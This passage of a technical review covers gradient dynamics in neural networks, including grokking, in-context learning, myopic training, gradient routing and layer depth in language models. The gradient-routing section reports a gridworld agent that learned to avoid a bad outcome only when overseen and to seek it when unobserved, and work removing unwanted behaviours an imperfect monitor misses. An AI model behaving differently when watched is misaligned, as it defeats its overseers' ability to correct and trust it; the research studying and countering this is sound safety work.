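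The proof applies the chain rule backward from the loss. At the logits, the error signal is the predicted probabilities minus the label, and its length is at most √(2 × loss). Passing back through the feed-forward part multiplies this length by at most K. The derivative of h with respect to ℓⱼ is αⱼ × (vⱼ − h), which has length at most 2V. Multiplying these three limits gives the bound.

The square-root bound understates how much the error signal shrinks as the loss falls. At a loss of 0.0001, the bound on the signal's length is 0.014, but the wrong answers have a total probability of only 0.0001, so the true length is at most 0.00014. For small losses, the signal shrinks in proportion to the loss itself. However, K can grow while the network memorizes, which loosens the bound.

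However, the lemma applies to the feed-forward part as well as to attention, because the error signal at the logits is a factor in the gradient of every weight in the network. Attention is at a disadvantage only if the feed-forward part has already found a solution when the signal fades and attention has not. The lemma does not establish which part learns first, but Hidajat and colleagues argue separately that the feed-forward part does, because it is closer to the output.

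They divide training into four phases. The feed-forward part memorizes the data, and the attention gradient collapses. Weight decay then shrinks the feed-forward weights until they can no longer store all the memorized data. The loss rises slightly, which makes the attention gradient grow again, and attention shifts to the two numbers. Once both numbers receive enough attention, the network generalizes.

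From this they derive a waiting time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the rate of weight decay, and present it as a lower limit on the delay. But the derivation starts from an upper limit on the weight norm, so it actually gives the longest time weight decay should need to shrink the weights. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) surveyed 384 training configurations and found a weaker dependence, with grokking time proportional to λ^−0.64. Doubling weight decay would then make grokking about 1.6 times as fast instead of twice as fast. Doubling the data made it about four times as fast. These networks had no attention layers, so they don't test the formula directly, but they show that grokking can be delayed without starved attention.

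### Tests of explaining away

Hidajat and colleagues trained their transformer on 30% of the pairs and recorded the gradient at the attention weights. The gradient rose sharply during memorization, then fell by several orders of magnitude, and stayed well below the limit in the lemma. Attention moved towards the two numbers before test accuracy rose, as the theory predicts.

They then added a loss term to give attention a signal that does not depend on the prediction error. The term penalized the distance (KL divergence) between the head's shares and the ideal shares of one half for each number. Its slope with respect to ℓⱼ is token j's current share minus its ideal share. If all five tokens have a share of 0.2, the slope is −0.3 for each number and +0.2 for each of the other tokens, however small the prediction error is. Networks with this penalty grokked sooner, and the delay was roughly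 inversely proportional to the penalty's strength until it reached a floor. Applying the penalty only briefly at the start of training worked almost as well. When they instead fixed attention at the ideal shares for the whole run, the feed-forward part also generalized far earlier than in ordinary training.

These interventions are good evidence that attention is a bottleneck in this network, but weaker evidence that a fading gradient caused the bottleneck, because the penalty also gives attention information about which tokens matter. That information would help even if attention were learning slowly for some other reason. Penalties that made attention more concentrated without specifying where also helped, but less. A more direct test would hold back the feed-forward part, as the freezing experiments on branches did, and check whether attention then learns sooner by itself.

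The network was trained with AdamW, which complicates the explanation. Even if the attention gradient shrinks a thousandfold and stays small, the update steps largely return to their earlier size, unless the gradient is so tiny that the small constant Adam adds to its divisor dominates. The gradient's direction may therefore matter more than its size. In the networks of Prieto and colleagues, much of the gradient after memorization scaled up the logits.

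The task is the other complication, because the network does not have to learn which tokens carry information before it can use them. The start marker, plus sign and equals sign are the same in every example, so attention to them adds only a constant to h. Each number gets a fifth of the attention even when attention is spread equally over all five tokens, and the network must use both numbers to memorize the pairs. Attention may still need to sharpen, since a weaker input requires a steeper feed-forward part to separate the answers.

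On sparse parity and permutation composition, the transition was noisier or came sooner. The attention gradient stayed below the limit on each task, but the limit was generous and so easy to meet.

### A strategy that appears and then fades

Transformers can also do in-context learning, which means learning from examples in their input without changing their weights. In-weights learning instead relies on associations stored during training. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studies a task that permits both.

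Each training sequence contains two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a third picture that the network has to label. The third picture always shows the same character as one of the first two, usually drawn differently. There are 12,800 characters, and each keeps its label throughout training. The network can therefore either match the third picture to an earlier one and copy its label, or remember which label belongs to which character.

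The transformer had two attention layers with eight heads each and no feed-forward layers. To see which strategy it used, the researchers tested it on sequences with the two labels swapped. A network that copies from the context gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the label from training. In-context learning appeared first and dominated early on. The two strategies coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and then in-context learning faded.

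The final network used its memory to select which of the two labels in the context fitted the third picture, and then copied that label. Singh and colleagues call this hybrid strategy "context-constrained in-weights learning". The network did not answer from memory alone, since it was correct only 0.08% of the time when the right label was absent from the context. When the right label was present but next to the wrong picture, the network picked it over the other label 98.7% of the time.

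The two strategies used the same second layer, whose heads attended to the chosen label and copied it to the output. For in-context learning, first-layer heads attended from each label to the picture before it, which let the second layer match pictures. For the hybrid, they attended from each label to itself instead.

To confirm this, the researchers combined weights from different points in the same run. When they put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, in-context learning rose and fell almost as before. When they held the first layer's weights at their values from an earlier point, the balance between the strategies stopped changing from that point on. The switch therefore happened in the first layer, while the second layer stayed nearly the same and served a different strategy.

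### Rivals that help each other

When two strategies share a layer, one can help the other form. Singh and colleagues trained a network on sequences whose labels changed every time, so that only in-context learning could work. The network got stuck on a long plateau, even though no other strategy was competing. When they gave it the second layer from the end of the original run and kept that layer fixed, it learned quickly.

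That second layer might have been useful only because the original network had used in-context learning earlier. To rule this out, the researchers took second layers from a network trained on data that only the hybrid could solve. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences still let in-context learning form. Earlier ones were not developed enough, and later ones had probably become too specialized.

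Some evidence also suggests that the circuits compete. Networks that had fully learned the hybrid did not develop in-context learning when the researchers switched them to the original task. This could be because too little error remained to drive learning, as in gradient starvation. But the late second layers had also failed on data that only in-context learning could solve, where plenty of error remained. Specialization in the shared layer may therefore be part of the reason.

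In a further test in the other direction, the researchers prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, which blocked in-context learning throughout training. The hybrid developed on almost the same schedule as before. If in-context learning had mainly been using up error that the hybrid needed, blocking it should have sped the hybrid up. Either the competition for error was weak, or in-context learning helped the hybrid roughly as much as it harmed it.

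Under the update rule for a single component, a second strategy weakens the component's gradient signal if it lowers the error, but strengthens the signal if it builds useful weights downstream. The first-layer heads needed a second layer that could copy labels, and training on either strategy could build one.

Singh and colleagues put both effects into a small mathematical model:

loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α × |a|² × |d|²

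E₁ is the error of the in-context mechanism, which has to learn three lists of numbers, a, b and c. E₂ is the error of the hybrid, which has to learn d, b and c. Both mechanisms train b and c towards the same targets, to represent the shared second layer. The last term penalizes having both a and d, to represent competition in the first layer. The hybrid takes longer to learn because d is eight times as long as a.

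The signal from E₂ to d is multiplied by E₁ + μ, where μ stands for any remaining disadvantage of in-context learning. The signal therefore weakens as the in-context mechanism improves. With μ = 0.1 it never disappears, and in simulations d eventually grew and drove a to zero. With μ = 0 the in-context mechanism stayed. This suggested that reducing the disadvantage in the real network might preserve in-context learning there too. Matching two different drawings of a character is harder than matching identical pictures, so the researchers made the matching picture in the context identical to the third picture. In-context learning then persisted, and it showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer.

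*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) also reports a shift from in-context to in-weights learning in a different set-up, so this sequence is not unique to this task. The evidence for cooperation is narrower because it comes from swapping layers in one small architecture.

### From growth and decline to gradients

"Competition" rests on different kinds of measurement in these experiments:

| Study | Tracked during training | Changed by the researchers |
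|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues | Logits, weight norm and test accuracy | Dataset size, weight decay |
| Merrill and colleagues | Weight norm of neurons, predictions of subnetworks | Weight decay, difficulty of the task |
| Prieto and colleagues | Direction of the updates | Softmax, part of the gradient |
| Sager and colleagues | Gradient at each neuron, outgoing weights | Gradient and weight decay at each neuron |
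| Hidajat and colleagues | Gradient at the attention weights, attention shares | Attention, feed-forward norm |
| Singh and colleagues | Accuracy on special tests, attention patterns | Weights of one layer, allowed attention |

Only three of these studies measured gradients, and they did so for neurons, an attention head or whole sets of weights. None separated the gradient that strengthens one circuit from the gradient that strengthens a competing one. Varma and colleagues and Merrill and colleagues inferred competition from one circuit growing as another declined. Singh and colleagues intervened more directly, but on weights and attention patterns, so their results show that one strategy affects another, not how the gradient changed.

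A frequency can fall behind without losing gradient signal to a competitor, as the losing frequencies did in the neurons that He and colleagues studied. Similarly, a late rise in test accuracy does not necessarily mean that a new circuit has replaced an old one. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that transformers followed the same reasoning paths whether or not they had grokked, and concluded that grokking mostly connected memorized facts to circuits that already existed.

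Circuits that share heads are hard to separate by dividing up the weights, but they can sometimes be separated by direction in weight space. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) does this for a two-layer transformer that learns to complete pairs of tokens. In its theory, the learned weights are confined to 28 interpretable directions. Learning was concentrated in four of these, three for in-context learning and one for in-weights learning. Projecting the gradient onto these four directions at each step would show how much of it strengthens each strategy, and whether progress in one reduces the gradient signal to the other.

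## Experiments that split, block or reroute the gradient

Most of the circuit experiments changed the data, the weights or the attention pattern, which changed the gradient indirectly. A more direct test is to change the gradient itself. Researchers have separated it by source, deleted part of it or restricted it to chosen weights, and then compared what the networks learned.

### Gradient from later tokens

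A language model has a separate loss for each token it predicts. The same weights work at every position in the text, but suppose for a moment that each position had its own copy of them. The copy at position i affects the prediction made there. It also affects later predictions, because later positions can attend to position i. If the losses are added up, the gradient for the real, shared weights is

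sum over positions i, and over every j from i onwards, of (slope of the loss at j in the copy at i)

In a text with 64 predictions, 64 of the gradient terms link a position to its own loss and 2,016 link a position to a later loss. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call the second kind "off-diagonal" and ask what the network learns from them.

A model's activations at one token often carry information about tokens further ahead. One explanation is pre-caching, in which the network computes something at a position only because it will help later, and this requires the off-diagonal gradient terms. The other, which Wu and colleagues call the breadcrumbs hypothesis, is that whatever helps with the next token also happens to help with later ones, which can occur without those terms.

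Myopic training uses a stop-gradient to block gradients that would flow from the losses at later positions into the computation of activations at earlier positions. Later positions can still read those activations, and the weights that read them still learn.

For example, suppose a model has two positions and uses its single weight a at the first, where the loss is ½(a − 1)². The second position reads a value computed with a, and its loss is ½(a − 3)². Ordinary training settles at a = 2, with a total loss of 1. Myopic training ignores the second loss and settles at a = 1, with a total loss of 2. The difference of 1 is the myopia gap.

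A second measure, the local myopia bonus, is how much an ordinary trained model's current predictions could improve if the model were optimized for them alone, with the activations from earlier positions held fixed. In the example, changing a from 2 to 1 would lower the first loss by 0.5.

Like the earlier stop-gradient example, myopic training doesn't in general follow the gradient of any single function. Wu and colleagues prove that it converges to a myopic solution, but the proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep networks don't have.

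Their first experiment used a task designed to reward pre-caching. Each step supplies a random number x. The target is usually x itself, but with probability p it is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer transformer can compute each sine when the number arrives, before it is needed, and add up the stored values later. Without pre-caching, a single layer has to compute ten sines at once. The losses below are divided by p, and a model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26.

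| p | Myopic training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.0074 |

With p = 0.01, a stored sine has a 90% chance of never being used, but the ordinary network still learned to store it. The current number's sine could be read from the activations after the first layer with linear probes, which are simple models that predict a quantity from activations.

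The effect was much smaller in natural language. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A network that couldn't use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic network kept 94% of the benefit of context. It did better than the ordinary network on the first tokens of a passage but worse on later ones.

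To estimate the local bonus, the researchers trained another network only to predict the next token, using activations for earlier tokens from the frozen ordinary network. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 better than the ordinary network's. Helping with later tokens therefore made the ordinary network only slightly worse at the current one.

The gap grew with model size in the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These runs started from ordinary pretrained models because training the larger ones from scratch would have taken more data. A larger model may have had more pre-caching to unlearn in the same amount of training, so the trend is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 comparison. The passages were 64 tokens long, so the results show little about planning over whole paragraphs.

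### Direct, pre-cached and shared parts

Myopic training treats everything that isn't pre-caching as one signal. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, split the gradient further. They choose one point in the network, the residual stream at a particular layer and position, and sort the paths by which the losses affect the weights:

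- The direct part passes through the chosen point and comes from the loss at the same position.
- The pre-cached part passes through the chosen point and comes from losses at later positions.
- The shared part doesn't pass through the chosen point. It can still change what the network computes there, because the same weights work at every position.

Backpropagation adds up the contributions of all paths, and each path belongs to exactly one group, so the parts sum to the whole gradient. A stop-gradient at the chosen point separates the parts. Suppose a weight gets a slope of −2 from the current loss and −3 from later losses, and a stop-gradient changes these to −0.5 and −2. The direct part is the −1.5 removed from the first slope, the pre-cached part is the −1 removed from the second, and the shared part is the −2.5 that remains. Together they add up to −5. Choosing a different point would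 divide the same −5 differently.

To find which part of the update produced a feature, Rofin and colleagues train the network twice. After the first run, they use a probe to find the direction that represents the feature in the finished network. The second run repeats the first with the same random seed and data order. At each step of this run, they measure how far each part of the update moves the feature towards its final value, and they add up these influences over the run. For Adam, they keep a separate momentum for each part so that the parts still add up to the actual step.

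They applied this to a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello from the list of moves so far. Earlier research had found that such networks represent the board, but unreliably. At any moment, some squares affect which moves are legal next and others don't. The 95% confidence intervals for the influences were:

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
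|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For the squares that don't matter yet, the direct influence was indistinguishable from zero. The network learned them mainly through the shared part, because the same squares matter at other positions, and partly through pre-caching. It also represented them less accurately, which helps explain the unreliable boards.

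The mix was different in small language models trained on children's stories. The direct part of the gradient produced most of what the models learned about parts of speech and grammatical roles, and myopic models represented these about as well as ordinary ones. The exception was a feature for how far into the story a token came, which pre-caching began to affect partway through training.

Repeating a training run is too expensive for a large model, so the researchers used an approximation for Google's Gemma 2. They switched off one feature at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. Features with a very high or very low ratio between the two effects were more often related to code or other formal structure. This method describes only the finished model and models close to it, and can't reconstruct its training history.

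Researchers also fitted a linear map that predicts tokens up to five positions ahead from Gemma's activations. If pre-caching produced the look-ahead, the map should rely most on the features with the most effect on later tokens. It relied on those features less than on others, which favors the breadcrumbs explanation.

### How networks adapt to a block

If a network fails to learn an ability when a gradient signal is blocked, that signal was necessary for learning it in that set-up. Rofin and colleagues give a clear example, using a task where the second half of each sequence repeats the tokens that most often followed "A" in the first half. The solution needs a first layer that marks where the previous token was "A" and a second layer that uses those marks. Myopic networks couldn't learn it, even though every position had its own loss.

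We can conclude much less when an ability survives the block, because the network may have learned it another way. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (2026) demonstrated this kind of adaptation by adding gates to the attention layers of a 1.7-billion-parameter model and comparing trained gates with fixed random ones. With the model's weights frozen, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 10.71 with trained gates and 42.26 with random ones. When some of the model's weights could adapt, the advantage of trained gates shrank. These gates constrain the forward pass instead of the gradient, but a network can compensate for a missing gradient in the same way.

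The myopia gap of 0.12 therefore measures how well a network can perform without signals from later tokens, but an ordinary network might still rely on them heavily. Wu and colleagues point out that the gap can also be small because a large gain at current positions offsets a large loss at later ones, so the bonus of 0.02 is better evidence that GPT-2 sacrifices little at current positions to help later ones.

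The position of the block matters too. On the children's stories, Rofin and colleagues got a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap is six times the one for GPT-2 even though the networks were tiny, which doesn't fit the idea that pre-caching matters mainly in large models. The two experiments used different data, but they also blocked the gradient at different points. In attention, each earlier position supplies a key, which determines how much attention it gets, and a value, which is the information it passes on. Wu and colleagues let later losses train the weights that compute keys and values. Rofin and colleagues describe a block placed after that computation, which would leave these weights to learn only from each token's attention to itself. Some of the larger gap may therefore come from poorly trained attention.

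Attribution avoids the problem of adaptation because it measures an ordinary run without changing it. But it credits each part of the gradient only with its immediate effect. If pre-caching updates first build a feature and the direct signal then strengthens it, attribution gives most of the credit to the direct signal, even if the feature would never have formed without pre-caching.

### Gradient routing

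*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks gradients differently for different examples to control which examples train which part of a network. The forward pass runs as usual. During the backward pass, the method multiplies the error signal at chosen points by a mask that depends on the example's label. A mask of 1 lets the signal through and a mask of 0 blocks it. The optimizer then uses the resulting gradients.

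In the three-weight network, the error signal at h was −0.5 and the slopes were −0.5, −2 and −1. Applying a mask of 0 to the error signal at h makes the slope for w₁ zero and leaves the other two unchanged. The output is still 2 and the loss is still 0.5, but this example no longer changes w₁.

The first test used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code, here 32 numbers, and then rebuilds the image from it. Images of the digits 0–4 could train the encoder only through the top half of the code, and images of 5–9 only through the bottom half. The researchers then trained a separate decoder to rebuild every digit from the bottom half alone. It could rebuild 5–9, but for 0–4 it produced almost the same blur each time.

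Ordinary training does not produce this split. An autoencoder trained on one set of digits can usually rebuild the other set as well, because digits share many strokes. An extra loss term that penalized large values in the code also helped routing produce the split.

Cloud and colleagues wanted to train a language model with an ability that could later be deleted. They trained a 28-million-parameter transformer on children's stories, 20% of which mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. Before training, they added extra neurons to some layers. On selected tokens in the forest stories, they reduced the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that most of the learning happened in the extra neurons. After training, they deleted the extra neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories.

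Deleting the routed neurons made the model worse at forest stories, but also at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of routed data. A virology test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters had the same weakness. The researchers routed only 20 words, such as "virus" and "genome", and deleting the routed neurons at first raised the loss by 1.94 on general text and 1.69 on virology text.

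After a little fine-tuning on general text and 20 steps of retraining on two virology samples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology, but only 0.03 above it on general text. Leaving the 20 routed words out of the loss calculation barely changed the virology figure, so the ability to predict related words had moved too, even though the researchers never routed those words. But retraining on two samples is a weak attempt at relearning, so the removal may be less robust than it looks.

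The third experiment is the most relevant to the question of separate goals. An agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid where each episode ended at one of two squares, a diamond or a ghost, and the researchers wanted it to reach the diamond. They could tell which square it had reached only if that square was under oversight, and the agent could see which squares were. The agent's network had two expert subnetworks, one for each square, and a gate that mixed their outputs. When the agent reached a square under oversight, the gradient went only to the expert for that square, and the gate learned to favor that expert. All other episodes trained the whole network as usual.

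When used alone after training, the diamond expert did about as well with 5% oversight as other methods did with six times as much. An agent trained with an ordinary penalty for reaching the ghost under oversight learned to avoid ghosts when overseen and to head for nearby ghosts when not.

Two parts of one network can acquire different targets when they receive gradients from different episodes. In this experiment, the researchers chose the parts, the labels and the masks. Nobody sets a mask in ordinary training, and the experiment doesn't show that the natural differences between gradient signals are large or steady enough to have the same effect.

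### Absorption

Routing kept working when many of the forest stories had no labels. Deleting the extra neurons removed more of the ability than leaving the labelled stories out of training did, which is surprising because the unlabelled stories trained every part of the network.

Cloud and colleagues call the effect absorption and propose that it happens in three steps. First, labelled examples build features in the chosen region. Those features then help predict similar unlabelled examples, which reduces the error on them. Because less error is left, the rest of the network gets a weaker training signal to learn the same features.

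This makes use of gradient starvation. In the two-component example, let u be the output of the chosen region and v the output of the rest of the network. Once labelled examples have raised u to 4, v receives a gradient signal of 0.018 instead of 0.5 from an unlabelled example of the same kind.

A comparison with an older method, DEMix, supports this account. DEMix also gives each kind of data its own expert, but runs only one expert per layer on a given example. Unlabelled forest stories went through the general expert, so the forest expert couldn't reduce the error on them. Deleting the forest expert removed the ability only when every forest story had a label.

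### Routing in larger models

Later work applies routing to larger models and places the mask differently. In the three-weight example, a mask at h stopped w₁ from learning but not w₂, which reads from h. If neither weight is supposed to learn from the example, w₂ still does. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead compute every slope as usual and then delete the slopes of the weights they want to protect. On some of the text they want the model to keep, they also switch off the removable weights during the forward pass, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.

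One experiment measured leakage in a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the part to remove. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens, a fifth of the Spanish text, had no label. After removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on the English stories plus 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage was therefore about 0.7%, the ratio of 965,000 to 144 million. Ordinary training on the unlabelled text would by definition give 100%. Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

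They also removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. For any given loss on general topics, the routed model was worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles, probably because those models still learned some biology from other articles. The routed model took 350 fine-tuning steps to relearn biology, compared with 50 for a model whose biology knowledge was suppressed after training.

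In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give each of four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp) its own small module next to a shared core. Switching modules on or off after a single training run gives many versions of the model, while filtering the data took five training runs to produce five versions.

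A model's knowledge score is the fraction of an ordinary training run needed to reach the same loss. With half the labels missing, the score on removed subjects was 0.60 for routing and 0.85 for filtering. With all the labels and one subject switched on, routing did about as well as training the core without the four subjects and adding small adapters for them afterwards. With all four subjects switched on, scores fell for the adapters but held steady for the routed modules.

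*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies routing after pretraining. An imperfect monitor flags unwanted behaviour, and flagged examples update only a removable module. When the module was removed after reinforcement learning, an 8-billion-parameter model showed almost none of the behaviour, including forms that the monitor couldn't detect. Without routing, removing the same module left much of the behaviour in place. Adam's divisor would have cancelled much of the rescaling that routing relies on, so the researchers calculated the divisor from the gradient before routing.

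| Study | Largest model | Cost | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters | 5 to 6% more computation for the same general loss | Small models, ability measured only by loss |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Same computation as one ordinary run, at most 10% more active feed-forward parameters | One run at each of the two largest sizes, no test of whether the separation survives instruction tuning |
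| Ward and colleagues | 8 billion (reinforcement learning), 32 billion (fine-tuning) | Often worse at the intended task than a reward penalty | Simple monitors, one run per method at 32 billion |

### What explains absorption

The effect has appeared in several set-ups, but its cause is less certain. A smaller error weakens the signal to every weight, including those in the chosen region. This weakening can explain why the rest of the network learns little from unlabelled examples, but not why the chosen region gets a larger share of what is learned. Ward and colleagues treat these as separate mechanisms, calling the smaller updates "inoculation" and using "absorption" only for the change in share.

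The way pathways grow would lead to a change in share. In the three-weight network, the path through w₁ and w₂ strengthened at a rate of w₁² + w₂² times the error. Suppose labelled examples have raised both weights on a path in the chosen region to 1, while both weights on an alternative path are still at 0.1. The same unlabelled example then strengthens the first path 100 times as fast as the second.

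Shilov and colleagues measured the size of the gradients in their bilingual model relative to the size of the weights they act on. On Spanish test examples, these relative gradients were much larger for the removable weights than for the protected ones, as absorption in the narrow sense predicts. But for the protected weights, they were about as large on Spanish as on English. Very little Spanish ended up in the protected weights, so the direction of the gradients probably matters as well as their size.

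In exploratory tests with small models, Ward and colleagues didn't find the same clear separation. They also suggest an explanation that applies only to reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training examples. A model that already earns reward through flagged behaviour gains less from trying behaviour the monitor misses, so the missed behaviour may rarely occur in training. Roland and colleagues attribute their result with missing labels to absorption but haven't tested that mechanism directly.

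### Changing the order of examples

Routing determines which weights can learn from an example. In *Dynamical Batching*, Ratier-Werbin, Lozano and Ruiz-García (2026) let every weight learn and changed only the mix of classes in each batch. They trained classifiers on batches that favored one class at a time. The favored class's share of the batch rose and fell over a few hundred steps, and then the next class was favored. The loss function for each example stayed the same, but the average loss that each step followed changed with the mix of classes. The last 5% of training used balanced batches.

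The main task was to separate three interlocking spiral arms with a network of 50 hidden units. At its peak, the favored class made up about 91% of the batch. Over 20 runs, test accuracy averaged 95.1% with cycling and 59.2% with balanced batches. Doubling the training time for balanced batches raised training accuracy only from about 71% to 75%.

Cycling may help by keeping the gradients from different classes from cancelling out. If the loss slopes for a weight are −2, 1 and 1 across the three classes, a balanced batch averages them to zero and the weight doesn't move. A batch with 80% from the first class and 10% from each of the others has an average slope of −1.4, so the weight moves.

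Ratier-Werbin and colleagues present the deadlock as a hypothesis, and the measurements only partly support it. The class gradients nearly cancelled in the small network that got stuck, but also in a network with 500 hidden units that learned the task from balanced batches. Cancellation means that training is near a point where the balanced gradient is zero, which can be a good solution or a bad one.

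They also asked which weights changed when the favored class changed. For each cycle, they found the smallest set of weights that carried 80% of the variation between classes. For balanced batches, they measured the ordinary fluctuations over the same stretches of training. The table shows the overlap between the sets from two consecutive cycles, calculated as the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

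| Network | Batches | Share of weights in the set | Overlap between cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hidden units | Balanced | 32% | 0.33 |
| 50 hidden units | Cycled | 19% | 0.59 |
| 500 hidden units | Balanced | 15% | 0.34 |
| 500 hidden units | Cycled | 3% | 0.70 |

Cycling therefore concentrated the differences between classes in fewer weights, and more of the same weights carried them each time. No mask determined which weights the network used. The larger network fitted the training data with either kind of batch, so the concentration wasn't just a side effect of better accuracy.

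Higher overlap doesn't seem to improve accuracy either. Across five artificial datasets, the overlap was about twice as high with cycling, even where accuracy didn't change. On CIFAR-10 photographs, cycling gave modest accuracy gains in two networks with limited capacity and no clear gain in two wider ones.

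## What is seen in language models during and after training

In ordinary training, developers don't choose which weights learn from which examples, but the network's design still distributes the gradient unevenly. In language models, the gradient differs across layers, between the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, and among connections that hardly affect the output.

### Credit across layers

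Most language models use pre-layer normalization, or pre-norm, in which each layer rescales its copy of the residual stream to a standard size before using it. The stream itself bypasses the layer unchanged through a skip connection.

During backpropagation, a layer's error signal is the sum of one part that comes directly from the output along the residual stream and one part that comes through each later layer. Ahmad, Cao and Yun (2026), in *CascadeFormer*, call the number of these parts the gradient fan-in. It falls steadily from the first layer to the last. If every layer passed back the signal it received plus an extra tenth in the same direction, the first layer of a 16-layer model would get about four times the signal of the last. When Ahmad and colleagues trained a 16-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters, the size of the gradient fell roughly linearly from the first layer to the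 last.

In the forward pass, the residual stream grows because every layer adds to it. If each layer adds a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the existing stream, the stream has length 2 after 4 layers, and the next addition is half as long as the stream. After 100 layers the stream has length 10, and the next addition is only a tenth as long. The model normalizes the stream once more before computing the logits, so the size of an addition matters only relative to the length of the stream.

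In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) report that nearly half the layers in modern models are less effective than expected, which they attribute to this growth. They removed single layers from open models such as LLaMA2 and Qwen3 and found that many deep layers, particularly those after the 18th, made little difference to scores on a general-knowledge test. In BERT-Large, an older model that normalizes the stream itself after each addition, the deep layers mattered most. BERT differs from the others in many ways, so they also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalized. The same difference appeared between these two models, which is good evidence that where a model normalizes affects which layers end up useful.

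The paper's theory is less convincing. It concludes that very deep layers do almost nothing if the variance of the stream, σ², grows exponentially with depth. But in the paper's formula, each layer multiplies σ² by about 1 + 1/σ, which is the same as adding σ. The variance therefore grows roughly as the square of the depth, much more slowly than an exponential. A late layer's influence still shrinks, but only in inverse proportion to its depth. The formula also assumes random, independent weights, so it describes the start of training better than the end.

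*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that, among models of the same width, the layers of deeper models were less effective and easier to interchange.

### What late layers do

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped layers one at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed what the layers after it computed and had little effect on predictions for later tokens, but it affected the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did. The late layers seem to refine the prediction largely independently of one another.

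Part of this result follows from the architecture. A layer's output at one position can affect later positions only through a higher layer. The last layer therefore gets no gradient from the losses at later tokens, and that gradient can reach the layers just below it by only a few routes. In the terms used for myopic training, pre-caching can shape the early layers much more than the late ones.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the depth at which models switch from building new features to refining a prediction. In Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of layers before the switch changed little with model size, training for long reasoning or problem difficulty. But the share depended heavily on how it was measured. For the largest models, it was 67% to 73% by one measure and 92% to 97% by another.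 By a third measure, the switch in the smallest reasoning model came at 75% of its depth on one dataset and 7% on another, so the finding that the share is stable is safer than any particular figure.

### Attempts to make depth count

If the growing residual stream weakens late layers, shrinking what each layer adds to it should help. Sun and colleagues divided each layer's normalized input by the square root of the layer's number. This lowered perplexity from 17.02 to 15.71 in a 1-billion-parameter model. In a smaller model, it made removing the deep layers reduce performance more.

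*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), however, found that this scaling concentrated computation in earlier layers and did not increase the use of later ones. In tests reported in *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, models with the scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while plain pre-norm models kept improving up to 256. The lower perplexity may therefore come from something other than better use of depth.

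Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, compared ten designs at a fixed size of about 400 million parameters, so that a deeper model also had to be narrower. They tuned the learning rate for each design. The table gives the validation loss for three of them:

| Design | 16 layers | 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 2.759 | 2.782 |
| Each layer attends to the outputs of all earlier layers | 2.751 | 2.718 |
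| Several parallel residual streams | 2.729 | 2.699 |

Making the models deeper and narrower helped the last two designs and hurt the first. Whether extra depth helps therefore depends on how the layers connect. But these designs change the forward pass as well as the gradient, so the comparison can't isolate the gradient's effect.

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether gradient size explains why late layers are less useful. They rescaled the gradients during training so that every layer's gradient had the same length, but this made the late layers even less useful. In a second experiment, they ran each of the last four layers of an eight-layer model several times with shared weights, and those layers became more important than the first four. They conclude that late layers lack a variety of gradient paths rather than sufficient gradient size.

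The second experiment has a simpler explanation. A layer that runs five times does more of the computation, so removing it should hurt performance more, whatever gradient it received. The first experiment is more informative because it suggests that a small gradient alone does not explain why late layers contribute little.

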